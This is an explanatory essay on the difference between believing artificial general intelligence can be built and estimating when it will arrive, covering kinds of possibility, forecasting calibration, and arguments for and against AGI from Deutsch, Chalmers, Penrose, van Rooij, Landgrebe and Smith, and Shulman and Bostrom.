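# Believing That Human-Built AI Is Possible and Estimating How Probable It Is

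## Two separate claims about a future technology

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People who write about it judge whether humans could ever build it and how likely somebody is to have built it by some date. The first judgement depends on what the laws of nature and human means allow. The second also depends on money, effort, politics, luck and how hard the problem turns out to be. People easily confuse the two in conversation, usually by saying "it is clearly possible, so it is probably coming soon".

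Suppose Joan and Peter are both 99 percent sure that humans can build AGI. Joan thinks there is a 5 percent chance that somebody will build it by the end of 2040, while Peter thinks the chance is 60 percent. They could still agree on most questions about brains, computers and physics. If Peter tries to persuade Joan of his estimate by arguing that AGI is possible, he is arguing for something she already believes.

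Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) wrote *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, whose judges had disclosed that they gave AGI by 2043 a chance of between about 10 and 45 percent. They told the judges "We agree AGI is possible" and added that they thought it likely in the long run, but put the chance by 2043 at 0.4 percent. To get that figure, they multiplied ten conditional probabilities, including 60 percent that someone invents the algorithms in time, 16 percent that running costs fall below $25 an hour, and 70 percent that no war derails the work. None of the ten is a probability that AGI is possible. They concede that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low answer, and their target, cheap machine labour at scale with robot bodies included, is much harder to reach than AGI as defined above. One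 can dispute the 0.4 percent on either ground, but it doesn't contradict their belief that AGI is possible.

### Four senses of "possible"

Joan and Peter agree only if they mean the same thing by "possible". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot happen or what people cannot do, each true for a different reason. Four of them help distinguish the senses of "possible" that matter for a technology.

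A thing is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. Nobody can be a married bachelor, and no discovery will change that, since "bachelor" means an unmarried man. A thing is physically possible if no law of nature forbids it, whether or not anyone knows how to do it. Travel faster than light is logically possible, since novelists describe it without contradicting themselves, but it is not physically possible because a law of nature forbids it.

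Technical feasibility also requires that people could achieve the thing with resources and knowledge they could realistically obtain. The encyclopedia's example of a technological "cannot" is a trip from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a fast enough plane. Physics allows the trip (a satellite in low orbit covers the distance in under fifteen minutes), and engineers may well make it possible one day. A crewed ship of a thousand tonnes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light looks likely to remain infeasible for longer. Relativity permits it, but its kinetic energy alone would equal roughly nine centuries of the world's energy use at the present rate, and nobody has a realistic way of getting that much.

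Anything technically feasible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible, so a person should never be more confident that something is possible in a narrower sense than in a wider one.

Epistemic possibility falls outside this nesting because it depends on what somebody knows. A thing is epistemically possible for a speaker if nothing the speaker knows rules it out. When a detective says that Fred cannot be the killer, the evidence rules Fred out, even though he may have had the strength, the weapon and the time to commit the crime. Something can also be epistemically possible but mathematically impossible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* uses the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. While nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, a mathematician can correctly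 say that it may be true and that it may be false, although one of those two is mathematically impossible.

Epistemic possibility also varies from person to person and from day to day, and it may depend on facts that people could easily have looked up. The same encyclopedia includes an example from the philosopher Ian Hacking. The mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says that a wreck may lie in a certain bay, when a careful reading would have put it at least thirty miles further south. Hacking concludes that the mate's statement was false, even though nobody knew at the time that the wreck wasn't in the bay.

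In the epistemic sense, "AGI is possible" is a very weak claim, because even someone who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that humans could ever build it can truthfully say so. Joan and Peter mean that building AGI is technically feasible, without specifying a date, and "can be built" means the same from here on.

### Which AGI?

Joan and Peter also need to be estimating the probability of the same technology. If Joan means machines that do nearly all paid work cheaply and Peter means a very good chatbot, their estimates of 5 percent and 60 percent may not conflict.

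Definitions of the technology differ a lot. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asks for programs that match any human at virtually any cognitive task and cost no more than the human would. *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and scores GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent on that scale. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked forecasters about a harder target, a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

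OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, in *Scientific American*, pointed out that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others the machines still lacked essential faculties. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI was here. Neither named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). For anyone whose definition is loose enough for Astra to meet, AGI is both possible and already here, so there is nothing left to forecast. Joan's 5 percent and Peter's 60 percent make sense only if they think no system has yet met their definition, so "virtually any cognitive task" has to be taken strictly.

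Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked. It cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for full automation of labour. But the report also finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different dates, as Joan and Peter do.

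### Credences, and the records that can stand behind them

The numbers that Joan and Peter give are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers between 0 (certainty that a statement is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). Davidson describes his own probabilities as "reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances", which is the right way to read nearly every published figure about AGI.

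Some credences are based on a base rate, which is the observed frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases. If 30 of the last 300 drugs to enter human trials reached the market, the base rate is 10 percent. Those 300 drugs are the reference class, the cases that someone considers similar enough to the new one to supply a rate. The base rate depends on the choice of class. A new cancer drug belongs to the class of all drugs and also to the class of cancer drugs, and if only 2 of 40 cancer drugs reached the market, the second class gives it a base rate of 5 percent. Finding any suitable reference class for AGI is a hard problem of its own.

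A forecaster's record can be checked even when the individual forecasts have no base rate. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated person gives each of many events a 70 percent chance, about 70 percent of them happen. Here is an invented record of 60 forecasts.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
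|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 30% | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

This forecaster did well at 10 and 70 percent and looks overconfident at 90. The evidence is weak, though, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see seven or fewer out of ten such forecasts come true about 7 percent of the time.

Calibration alone is also a poor measure of skill. In the table, 27 of the 60 events happened, so a colleague who answered "45 percent" to every question would have been perfectly calibrated but unhelpful. The Brier score accounts for this by averaging the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total when the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it doesn't. The four rows of the table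 add 1.8, 2.5, 4.2 and 2.5, for a total of 11.0. Dividing by 60 gives a Brier score of about 0.18. The colleague would score about 0.25, so the forecaster in the table gave more useful forecasts despite being less well calibrated.

### How the two claims fit together

A short identity connects the two judgements:

P(built by T) = P(can be built) × P(built by T, given that it can be built)

It follows from the rules of probability and the fact that nobody builds what cannot be built. If humans can't build AGI, the chance that it exists by date T is zero. The probability of arrival therefore comes entirely from the case where they can, so it can't exceed the probability of that case, which is the right-hand side. The numbers below are for Joan and Peter, with T at the end of 2040.

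| | Joan | Peter |
|---|---|---|
| P(can be built) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| P(built by 2040, given that it can be built) | 0.0505 | 0.606 |
| P(built by 2040) | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Joan and Peter give the same figure in the first row, so the whole gap in the last row comes from the middle one. If a lecture removed their last doubt about possibility and left the middle row unchanged, Joan would move from 5 percent to 5.05 and Peter from 60 percent to 60.6. If a sceptic instead talked both of them down to 50 percent on possibility, Joan would fall to about 2.5 percent and Peter to about 30, and their estimates would still differ by a factor of twelve. Only evidence about the middle row, such as the difficulty, effort and obstacles involved, could bring them together.

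The probability that AGI arrives by any given date cannot exceed the credence that it is possible, because the conditional probability cannot exceed 1. Someone who is 99 percent sure that AGI can be built could consistently give any probability from 0 to 99 percent that it will arrive by 2040. Davidson's estimates show how little this upper limit may affect the result in practice. His low estimate starts with a 20 percent weight on AGI being impossible and ends at a 1 percent chance of AGI by 2036. His high estimate starts with a 10 percent weight and ends at 18 percent. Raising the limit from 80 to 90 percent would by itself raise the result by about an eighth. The high result is eighteen times the low one, so nearly all of the difference comes from his other inputs.

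The identity also means that a person's credence that AGI is possible can't be lower than their credence that it will arrive by a given date. Peter, who gives 60 percent to arrival by 2040, must give at least 60 percent to the claim that AGI can be built. If he gave that claim only 50 percent, his conditional probability would have to be 1.2, and no probability is above 1. We can therefore infer a minimum for forecasters' credence in possibility even when they never mention it. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a discussion between the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil about the chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) produces systems more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo gave it more than 50 percent and Erdil about 20. Kokotajlo must therefore think it more likely than not that such an explosion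 is possible. Erdil's estimate implies a minimum of only about 20 percent, but he also gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. That means he gives full automation a 50 percent chance of arriving by then, so he must give at least 50 percent to the claim that it is achievable.

The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most panel members will agree that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20 percent by 2039, which is between Joan's and Peter's estimates, though medians from separate questions multiply only roughly. For an expert who trusts the panel to recognise AGI, the 80 percent is only a floor on the probability that humans can build it. That probability may be a good deal higher, because humans might be able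 to build AGI but fail to do so this century, or a war or government ban might stop them.

### What the 99 percent rests on

Suppose Joan says she is 99 percent sure that humans can build AGI, and gives it a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Both numbers are credences, and the first is no more based on counted cases than the second, though people often treat the first as knowledge and the second as guesswork. A manufacturer who tests 10,000 valves and sees 9,900 of them hold can report 99 percent as a frequency. Joan has no such trials to count, because the question of whether humans can build AGI has a single fixed answer. Her 99 percent measures how far she trusts her reasons for thinking they can.

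Those reasons are arguments, and most of them start from the fact that human brains exist. Suppose Joan's argument has two premises that together imply its conclusion, and she allows half a percent of doubt about each. Her total doubt about the premises is then at most 1 percent, so she should give the conclusion a probability of at least 99 percent. The arithmetic is sound, but she got the half percents by judging how likely each premise is to contain a mistake, not by counting anything.

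Counting how many of the technologies that experts once declared possible turned out to be possible would not show how reliable such judgments are. The successes are easy to record because somebody built them, but most of the failures would be missing from the count. A machine that nobody has built yet may be impossible or may only need more time, and the count can't show which, except where a law of nature settles the matter, as with perpetual motion. The tally would therefore come out close to 100 percent whatever the true rate.

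Scoring has the same problem. The 2040 forecasts can be scored when that year arrives. If AGI exists by then, Joan's 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.90 and Peter's 60 percent gets 0.16, where lower is better. If it doesn't, she scores 0.0025 and he scores 0.36. One question is far too few to show whether either of them is calibrated. The claim that AGI can be built has no date by which it must be settled. AGI's arrival would prove the claim true, but its absence in 2040, or in 2140, would leave the question open.

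If someone rejects Peter's 60 percent solely because it isn't based on a record of similar events, the same objection applies to the 99 percent. People have long disagreed about whether it is proper to state a number in such cases, and the strictest critics would reject both.

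## The arguments that human-built AI is possible

The human brain is a physical object that does every cognitive task in the definition of AGI. Its existence alone does not show that software could do the same tasks, or that people could work out how to write it.

### Deutsch's argument from universality

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a pioneer of quantum computation, argued that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. The Oxford Martin School (2012) carries an abridged version of his essay. He did not number his premises, but the argument comes to this:

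1. Brains are physical objects, so everything they do obeys the laws of physics.
2. Some program on a general-purpose computer can emulate anything that physical objects do, in arbitrarily fine detail, given enough time and memory.
3. Thinking is something that brains do.
4. People could find a program that thinks, and could afford to run it.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that a thinking program exists, at least in the way that a solution exists to a puzzle nobody has solved yet. That makes AGI physically possible. Joan and Peter use "can be built" to mean technically feasible, which also requires premise 4.

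A laptop illustrates a simple version of premise 2. It can do arithmetic, play chess or model the weather, because a small set of basic operations is enough for any computation. In 1985 Deutsch extended this idea to physical processes in general. Ordinary computers do not satisfy his principle exactly for quantum systems, so he described a universal quantum computer that does. He holds that the principle follows from the known laws of physics, whereas Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call it a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Both descriptions are fair, because mathematics can show what a quantum computer could simulate if quantum theory is correct, but only experiments can show whether the theory holds for everything in a brain. No experiment has yet found a process in the brain that breaks known physics.

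Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a blog review of the essay, suggests a shorter argument: if the brain can do it, a machine naturally should be able to as well. That is enough for someone who counts any artificial device as a machine. But AGI as defined earlier is software, and a person could accept the shorter argument while believing that only neurons, or something chemically very like them, can think. The argument from universality is meant to show that software could think too.

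This does not support premise 4, because a thinking program could exist even if people could never find it. Suppose somebody encrypts a letter with a 256-bit key and then loses the key. A short program that decrypts the letter exists, namely one that contains the right key, but finding it by trial could take 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or about 10⁷⁷, which is more than anyone will ever make.

The condition about "enough time and memory" also matters. Landgrebe and Smith put the number of interacting particles in a brain at roughly 10²⁶. Storing one byte for each would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives before the simulation started. A thinking program presumably wouldn't need to track every water molecule, but a programmer can't work out from the universality argument what to leave out.

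Deutsch believed premise 4 because humans have general intelligence and apes, in his view, do not. He inferred that the information for producing it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He concluded that the answer can't be very difficult and that a single idea may be missing, although it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". This inference is shaky because the human differences build on what the two species' brains have in common. A short list of changes that turns an ape into a person may be of little use to an engineer who has no ape brain to start from.

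### Copying a brain or repeating evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out two arguments that bear on premise 4, since each describes a way to human-level AI that doesn't wait for anyone to have Deutsch's great idea. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine, that is, a complex system whose parts interact according to laws.
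2. Humans will, before long, have the capacity to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour.
3. Such an emulation would be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the claim about capacity partly by saying that one can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as one likes. This is the universality argument again, and it has the same limits. He also points to the general progress of science. People understand and simulate biological machines better every decade, and they don't seem to be approaching a ceiling. Extrapolating from this progress is fairly safe over several centuries, but the argument would be much weaker over fifteen years because it would then depend entirely on how fast the progress is.

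His other argument starts from evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, by mechanical means and without miracles.
2. If evolution did that, humans can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution produced intelligence without foresight or intelligence of its own, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. Evolution's success is better evidence for premise 4 than the mere existence of brains, because it shows that a blind search has already found one working design. Chalmers lists several possible objections, including that evolution may have needed a history too long and complicated for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is hard to rule out by observation, since creatures who can ask the question exist only where evolution succeeded. Chalmers claims only a prima facie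 case. He admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult by 2010, but he still thought the balance of considerations "distinctly" favoured the view that AI would eventually be possible.

Both conclusions contain the phrase "absent defeaters". In the published paper, Chalmers defines a defeater as something that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a general loss of interest or a ban. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, had complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that the phrase meant absent anything that might get in the way. That would reduce the conclusion to the trivial claim that AI will arrive unless something stops it. The published definition is narrower, because researchers who never find the right algorithms have not met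 a defeater. They lacked the capacity in the first place. Chalmers concedes that the line blurs in places, for instance where resources run short.

With this definition, his conclusion is about what humans will be able to do, so an estimate of whether AI will arrive must also account for defeaters. Someone who thinks there is a 90 percent chance that humans will have the capacity by 2100, and a 20 percent chance that a defeater would then keep them from using it before that date, should give 72 percent to AI by 2100. Chalmers put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half" and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades of 2010. Neither estimate follows from his premises, which would be just as true if AI arrived in 2300.

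### Objections from Searle, Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus

Critics of AI often dispute different claims, even when they seem to dispute the same one. Some deny that a machine could have a mind, some deny that it could perform as well as a person, and some deny only that a particular method will work.

John Searle's 1980 objection is about minds. He imagined sitting in a room and following English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside take his replies for those of a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. He argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. Ned Block (1981) described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic stored table, and he denied that it is intelligent. Both thought experiments assume that the machine performs well. Chalmers believes that a system with the same internal computational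 structure as a brain would also have a mind, but his argument here doesn't depend on that. He uses "intelligence" to refer only to behaviour, and points out that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. The earlier definition of AGI is also about which tasks a system can do, so AGI could be possible even if Searle and Block are right about minds.

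Searle's other argument does bear on performance. People once compared the mind to a steam engine and later to a telegraph system, and he thought the computer was only the latest such comparison. Deutsch answered in the Oxford Martin School essay that universality is not a metaphor. Nobody showed that a steam engine could reproduce the behaviour of every other physical object, whereas physics gives good reason to think that a computer can. Deutsch's answer seems right as far as premises 1 to 3 go.

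J. R. Lucas, a philosopher, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, argued that no machine can match human performance. They relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which shows how to write down a true sentence about numbers that a given system of axioms and rules cannot prove, provided the system is consistent, mechanically specified and strong enough for arithmetic. They argued that a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so no such system can match her. The usual reply is that she knows the sentence is true only if she knows that the system is consistent, and she would have no way of knowing that about a system complicated enough to match a human mathematician. She can prove only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the system can prove that too.

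Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm reproduces, but he still regards it as a mechanical system, and Chalmers replies that people could then build artificial devices that use the same processes. If Penrose were right, AI in Chalmers's sense would still be possible, but Deutsch's premise 2 would be false and nobody could write AGI as a program for an ordinary computer, or for a quantum computer of the kind Deutsch described. The claim that AGI can be written as a program therefore depends on Penrose being wrong about the brain. According to Deutsch, most researchers in the quantum theory of computation think he is. Even if Penrose were right, most cognitive work makes little use of the ability to recognise Gödel sentences.

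Hubert Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972, when most AI researchers wrote programs that handled symbols according to explicit rules. Dreyfus argued that human thinking doesn't work that way. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed for a mechanical brain that works by processes below the level of symbols, such as those in a network of neurons, so he was objecting to one method of building AI. His criticism of the AI research of his time has held up well. But it largely doesn't apply to the leading systems of 2026, which are neural networks that learn from data and contain few handwritten rules.

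Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something non-physical helps produce human behaviour, as Descartes believed. If it does, premise 1 is false and human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a non-physical influence on behaviour that nobody could emulate. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled. This possibility presumably accounts for a little of Joan's remaining 1 percent of doubt.

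### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Engineers build most current AI systems by machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a program until its outputs fit a large set of examples. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that thinking is computation, but claim to prove that nobody can obtain human-like cognition through machine learning in a realistic amount of time. Their objection applies only to this method, but the AI industry depends on it.

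They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which consists of situations paired with the ways humans behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method that anyone ever invents. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, that does slightly better than guessing:

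Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of human-like behaviours in that situation, B is the set of all available behaviours, and n is the length of the situation's description. If 10 of 1,000 available behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1 percent of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of n. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

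Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this modest task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of n. Like most results of this type, theirs assumes that a large family of famously hard problems has no fast solution. The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver gets sample strings, each labeled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run the method on the samples, test the resulting program on new ones, and answer "perfect" whenever the program beat chance. That would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no fast learning method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude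 that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only looks human-like.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that van Rooij and colleagues use D in two senses. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the problem, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can sample efficiently. A learning method might work well on human behaviour but fail on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard, in which case the solver could not use it to solve that problem.

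Guerzhoy also points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to humans. If the proof were sound, one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and prove that no machine can feasibly learn to classify them. Neural networks were classifying them in 2012. One could also prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The theorem does show that no method learns every distribution quickly, but computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

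Anyone repairing the proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. Guerzhoy doubts that either step is easy. Human behaviour has a lot of structure (chess players make legal moves, for example), and practical learning systems have inductive biases, which are built-in leanings towards certain kinds of pattern. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had biases that suit natural images. A defender of the proof might reply that people can carry out algorithms whose outputs nobody could learn to predict, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that this is true but uninteresting if the key is missing from the data. He claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-like behaviour, not that he has proved they can.

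His criticism seems decisive against the proof, but it leaves the conclusion neither proved nor disproved. Even a repaired proof would apply only to people who learn from samples of behaviour. Someone who scanned a brain to emulate it would have information that Ingenia lacks. The theorem is also in some tension with experience. Language models give appropriate answers to long, unfamiliar questions vastly more often than a random choice among possible replies would, whereas van Rooij and colleagues say that systems built in practice fail to meet even their low standard. No finite set of tests can strictly refute that claim, because the theorem is about what happens as n grows without limit. But a sceptic who relies on the theorem should explain why the models do so well at the lengths people have tried.

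### Models that nobody can construct

Landgrebe and Smith (October 2026) make a broader claim, that no machine will ever achieve AGI. They argue that nobody can ever get the equations and starting state needed to simulate a complex system such as a human being in a changing environment. They are materialists, and they don't deny that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied both. Their objection is to premise 4, and it concerns how machines can perform.

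The technical core of their case is ergodicity. In an ergodic process, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a non-ergodic example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5 percent a round. But a typical gambler gets one good round for each bad one, which together multiply her wealth by 0.9 (1.5 × 0.6), so she loses about 5 percent a round. If each gambler starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,000, but the typical gambler has about 52 pence.

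Landgrebe and Smith say that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic too, so the past is an unreliable sample of the future. Machine learning usually assumes that the data a system receives in use will be of the same kind as its training data. If the data keep changing, a system that did well in training may perform poorly later.

This last step is correct, but the absence of a guarantee doesn't mean that a system will fail. Human brains also learn from a limited past and face a changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people respond adequately to new situations without preparation. They would have to show that no program could contain whatever enables people to do this. They say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single course of events and would not predict an open environment, but the simulation wouldn't need to predict it.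 A program that coped with an unpredictable environment as well as the simulated person does would already be AGI.

Landgrebe and Smith's strongest point is that nobody has a model of a brain or a way to measure its starting state. This is a real difficulty for building AGI by simulating particles, but less clearly one for other methods. Evolution produced brains without using equations for them. Engineers train neural networks without writing down a model of the task, and they often can't explain afterwards how the network does it. Landgrebe and Smith count trained networks as models and deny that training will ever produce an adequate one, but non-ergodicity alone doesn't establish that.

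### What the systems of 2026 add

If trained systems can already do a wide range of cognitive tasks, that is direct evidence about whether people can find a program that does virtually all of them. Landgrebe and Smith think much of the apparent evidence comes from bad tests. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored near 80 percent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed to solve and finding serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. OpenAI also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, probably because the solutions were in their training data. When SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that is not public, was released, leading models scored about 23 percent on it, while comparable models scored over 70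 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

Leaked solutions make a system look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which makes it look worse. The newer test also has longer and harder problems, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, so leaks explain only part of the gap. They concede that systems still achieve something on tests that resist leaks, and that a bad test cannot prove AGI impossible. But they predict that tests built from material that no system was trained on, and that developers can't easily optimise for, will show that machines can't cope with what is new to them.

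ARC-AGI-3 comes fairly close to such a test. The player has to work out the rules and goals of small, unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on its standard setup, and said it was not claiming that the model is AGI. The score counts against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction, because a system that could handle only what it had already seen should have done much worse. It doesn't settle whether AGI is possible, because small games are a narrow sample of cognitive tasks, and Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably answer that the world outside the games changes in less orderly ways.

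How much such a result should change someone's estimate depends on their starting estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that systems as capable as those of 2026 are four times as likely to appear in a world where humans can build AGI as in one where they can't. A sceptic who put the chance that humans can build AGI at 50 percent should then raise it to 80 percent. Joan, who already put it at 99 percent, should raise it to about 99.75. She can learn almost nothing more from these systems about whether AGI is possible, though she may learn a good deal about how much work remains.

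### Deutsch on possible and imminent

Deutsch has argued firmly that AGI is possible, but he has never thought that this made it close. In his 2012 essay at the Oxford Martin School, he wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades and that nobody at the time was better at programming an AGI than Alan Turing would have been in 1950. Seven years later, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he repeated that all thinking is a form of computation, but said that researchers would have to drop the technique of training a program to meet a testable objective. Developers kept using that technique and built the systems of 2026 with it.

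Their success does not refute Deutsch on his own terms, because he requires an AGI to do more than perform tasks well. He considers an AGI a person, who creates new explanations, chooses her own goals, and might decline to take the test. A program could therefore meet the definition of AGI used so far without meeting his.

Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* records a talk that Deutsch gave by Skype to a meeting at Trinity College, Cambridge. The talk took place between 2016 and 2025, because one of the sponsors, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in 2016 and Microsoft closed Skype in 2025. Deutsch was therefore not commenting on GPT-6 Astra. He called AGI inevitable but very hard, and saw no sign that it was imminent. Calling AGI inevitable is a stronger claim than calling it possible, because it implies that people will eventually build it,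 though not when.

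## Why knowing that a thing can be built does not say how hard it is

Chalmers used evolution's success to support the claim that humans can build AI. That success does not show that a working design is easy to find, even though a blind search found one on the only planet anyone has examined closely. As Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, a planet where the search failed would have no observers, so any observers would find that it had succeeded on their own planet, however hard it was.

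### A success that every observer sees

Suppose that human-level intelligence evolves either on one in 10 planets with life or on one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. (Shulman and Bostrom's easy case is "most planets with life", but the argument is the same.) In the easy case, simple designs for intelligence are plentiful and small improvements lead to them. In the hard case, such designs are rare, small improvements don't lead to them, and evolution needs extraordinary luck to find one. Brains exist either way, so AGI is physically possible in both cases, which differ only in how hard it is to find a design that works.

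Bayes's rule gives the effect of a piece of evidence on the odds between the two:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence, if easy) / P(evidence, if hard)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If a probe had picked a planet with life at random and found a civilisation there, the ratio would be 0.1 / 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁹⁹, and somebody who started at even odds could be almost certain of the easy case. But people ask about Earth because they evolved on it, not because they picked it at random. Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its own planet, in both the easy case and the hard case. The evidence therefore has probability 1 on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, whether they started even or at 99 to 1 in favour of the hard case. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe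 them.

The ratio is exactly 1 only if the universe is big enough that somebody would evolve somewhere even in the hard case. The observable universe, with something like 10²² stars or more, is far too small. If nothing lay beyond it, almost certainly nobody would evolve in the hard case, so our existence would be strong evidence against that case. But many cosmologists take seriously the idea that the universe is infinite or vastly larger than the part we can see, and in such a universe the objection holds.

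Most facts about life on Earth don't have this problem. In his slides for the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were very hard to evolve, people would probably live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is evidence that it isn't. Suppose sonar evolves on either 1 percent or 100 percent of the planets that have observers. Finding it on Earth then favours the 100 percent hypothesis by 100 to 1. An engineer who concluded from nature that sonar and intelligence are about equally hard to invent would be justified only in the conclusion about sonar.

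### Two rules that disagree

The ratio of 1 depends on a rule that philosophers dispute. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all the observers in some group, such as humans or evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, their own existence is also a reason, other things being equal, to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

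Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. You know all this, and you wake up in one of the rooms.

| | P(heads) before you see your room number | P(heads) once you learn it is 10 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling only | 1/2 | 100/101 |
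| With self-indication added | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under self-sampling alone, waking up is no evidence about the coin, since everybody wakes up on either outcome. A low room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, because everyone has a low number on heads but only 1 percent of people do on tails. With self-indication added, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, because a hundred times as many people wake up on tails. The low number then brings you back to even odds.

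Self-sampling gives a ratio of 1 for evolution, provided the group consists of beings who evolved intelligence. Self-indication weights each hypothesis by the number of observers in our position that it predicts, and the easy case predicts 10⁹⁹⁹ times as many as the hard case. This is the same ratio as for a randomly chosen planet, so anyone who accepts self-indication can make the naive inference with its original strength.

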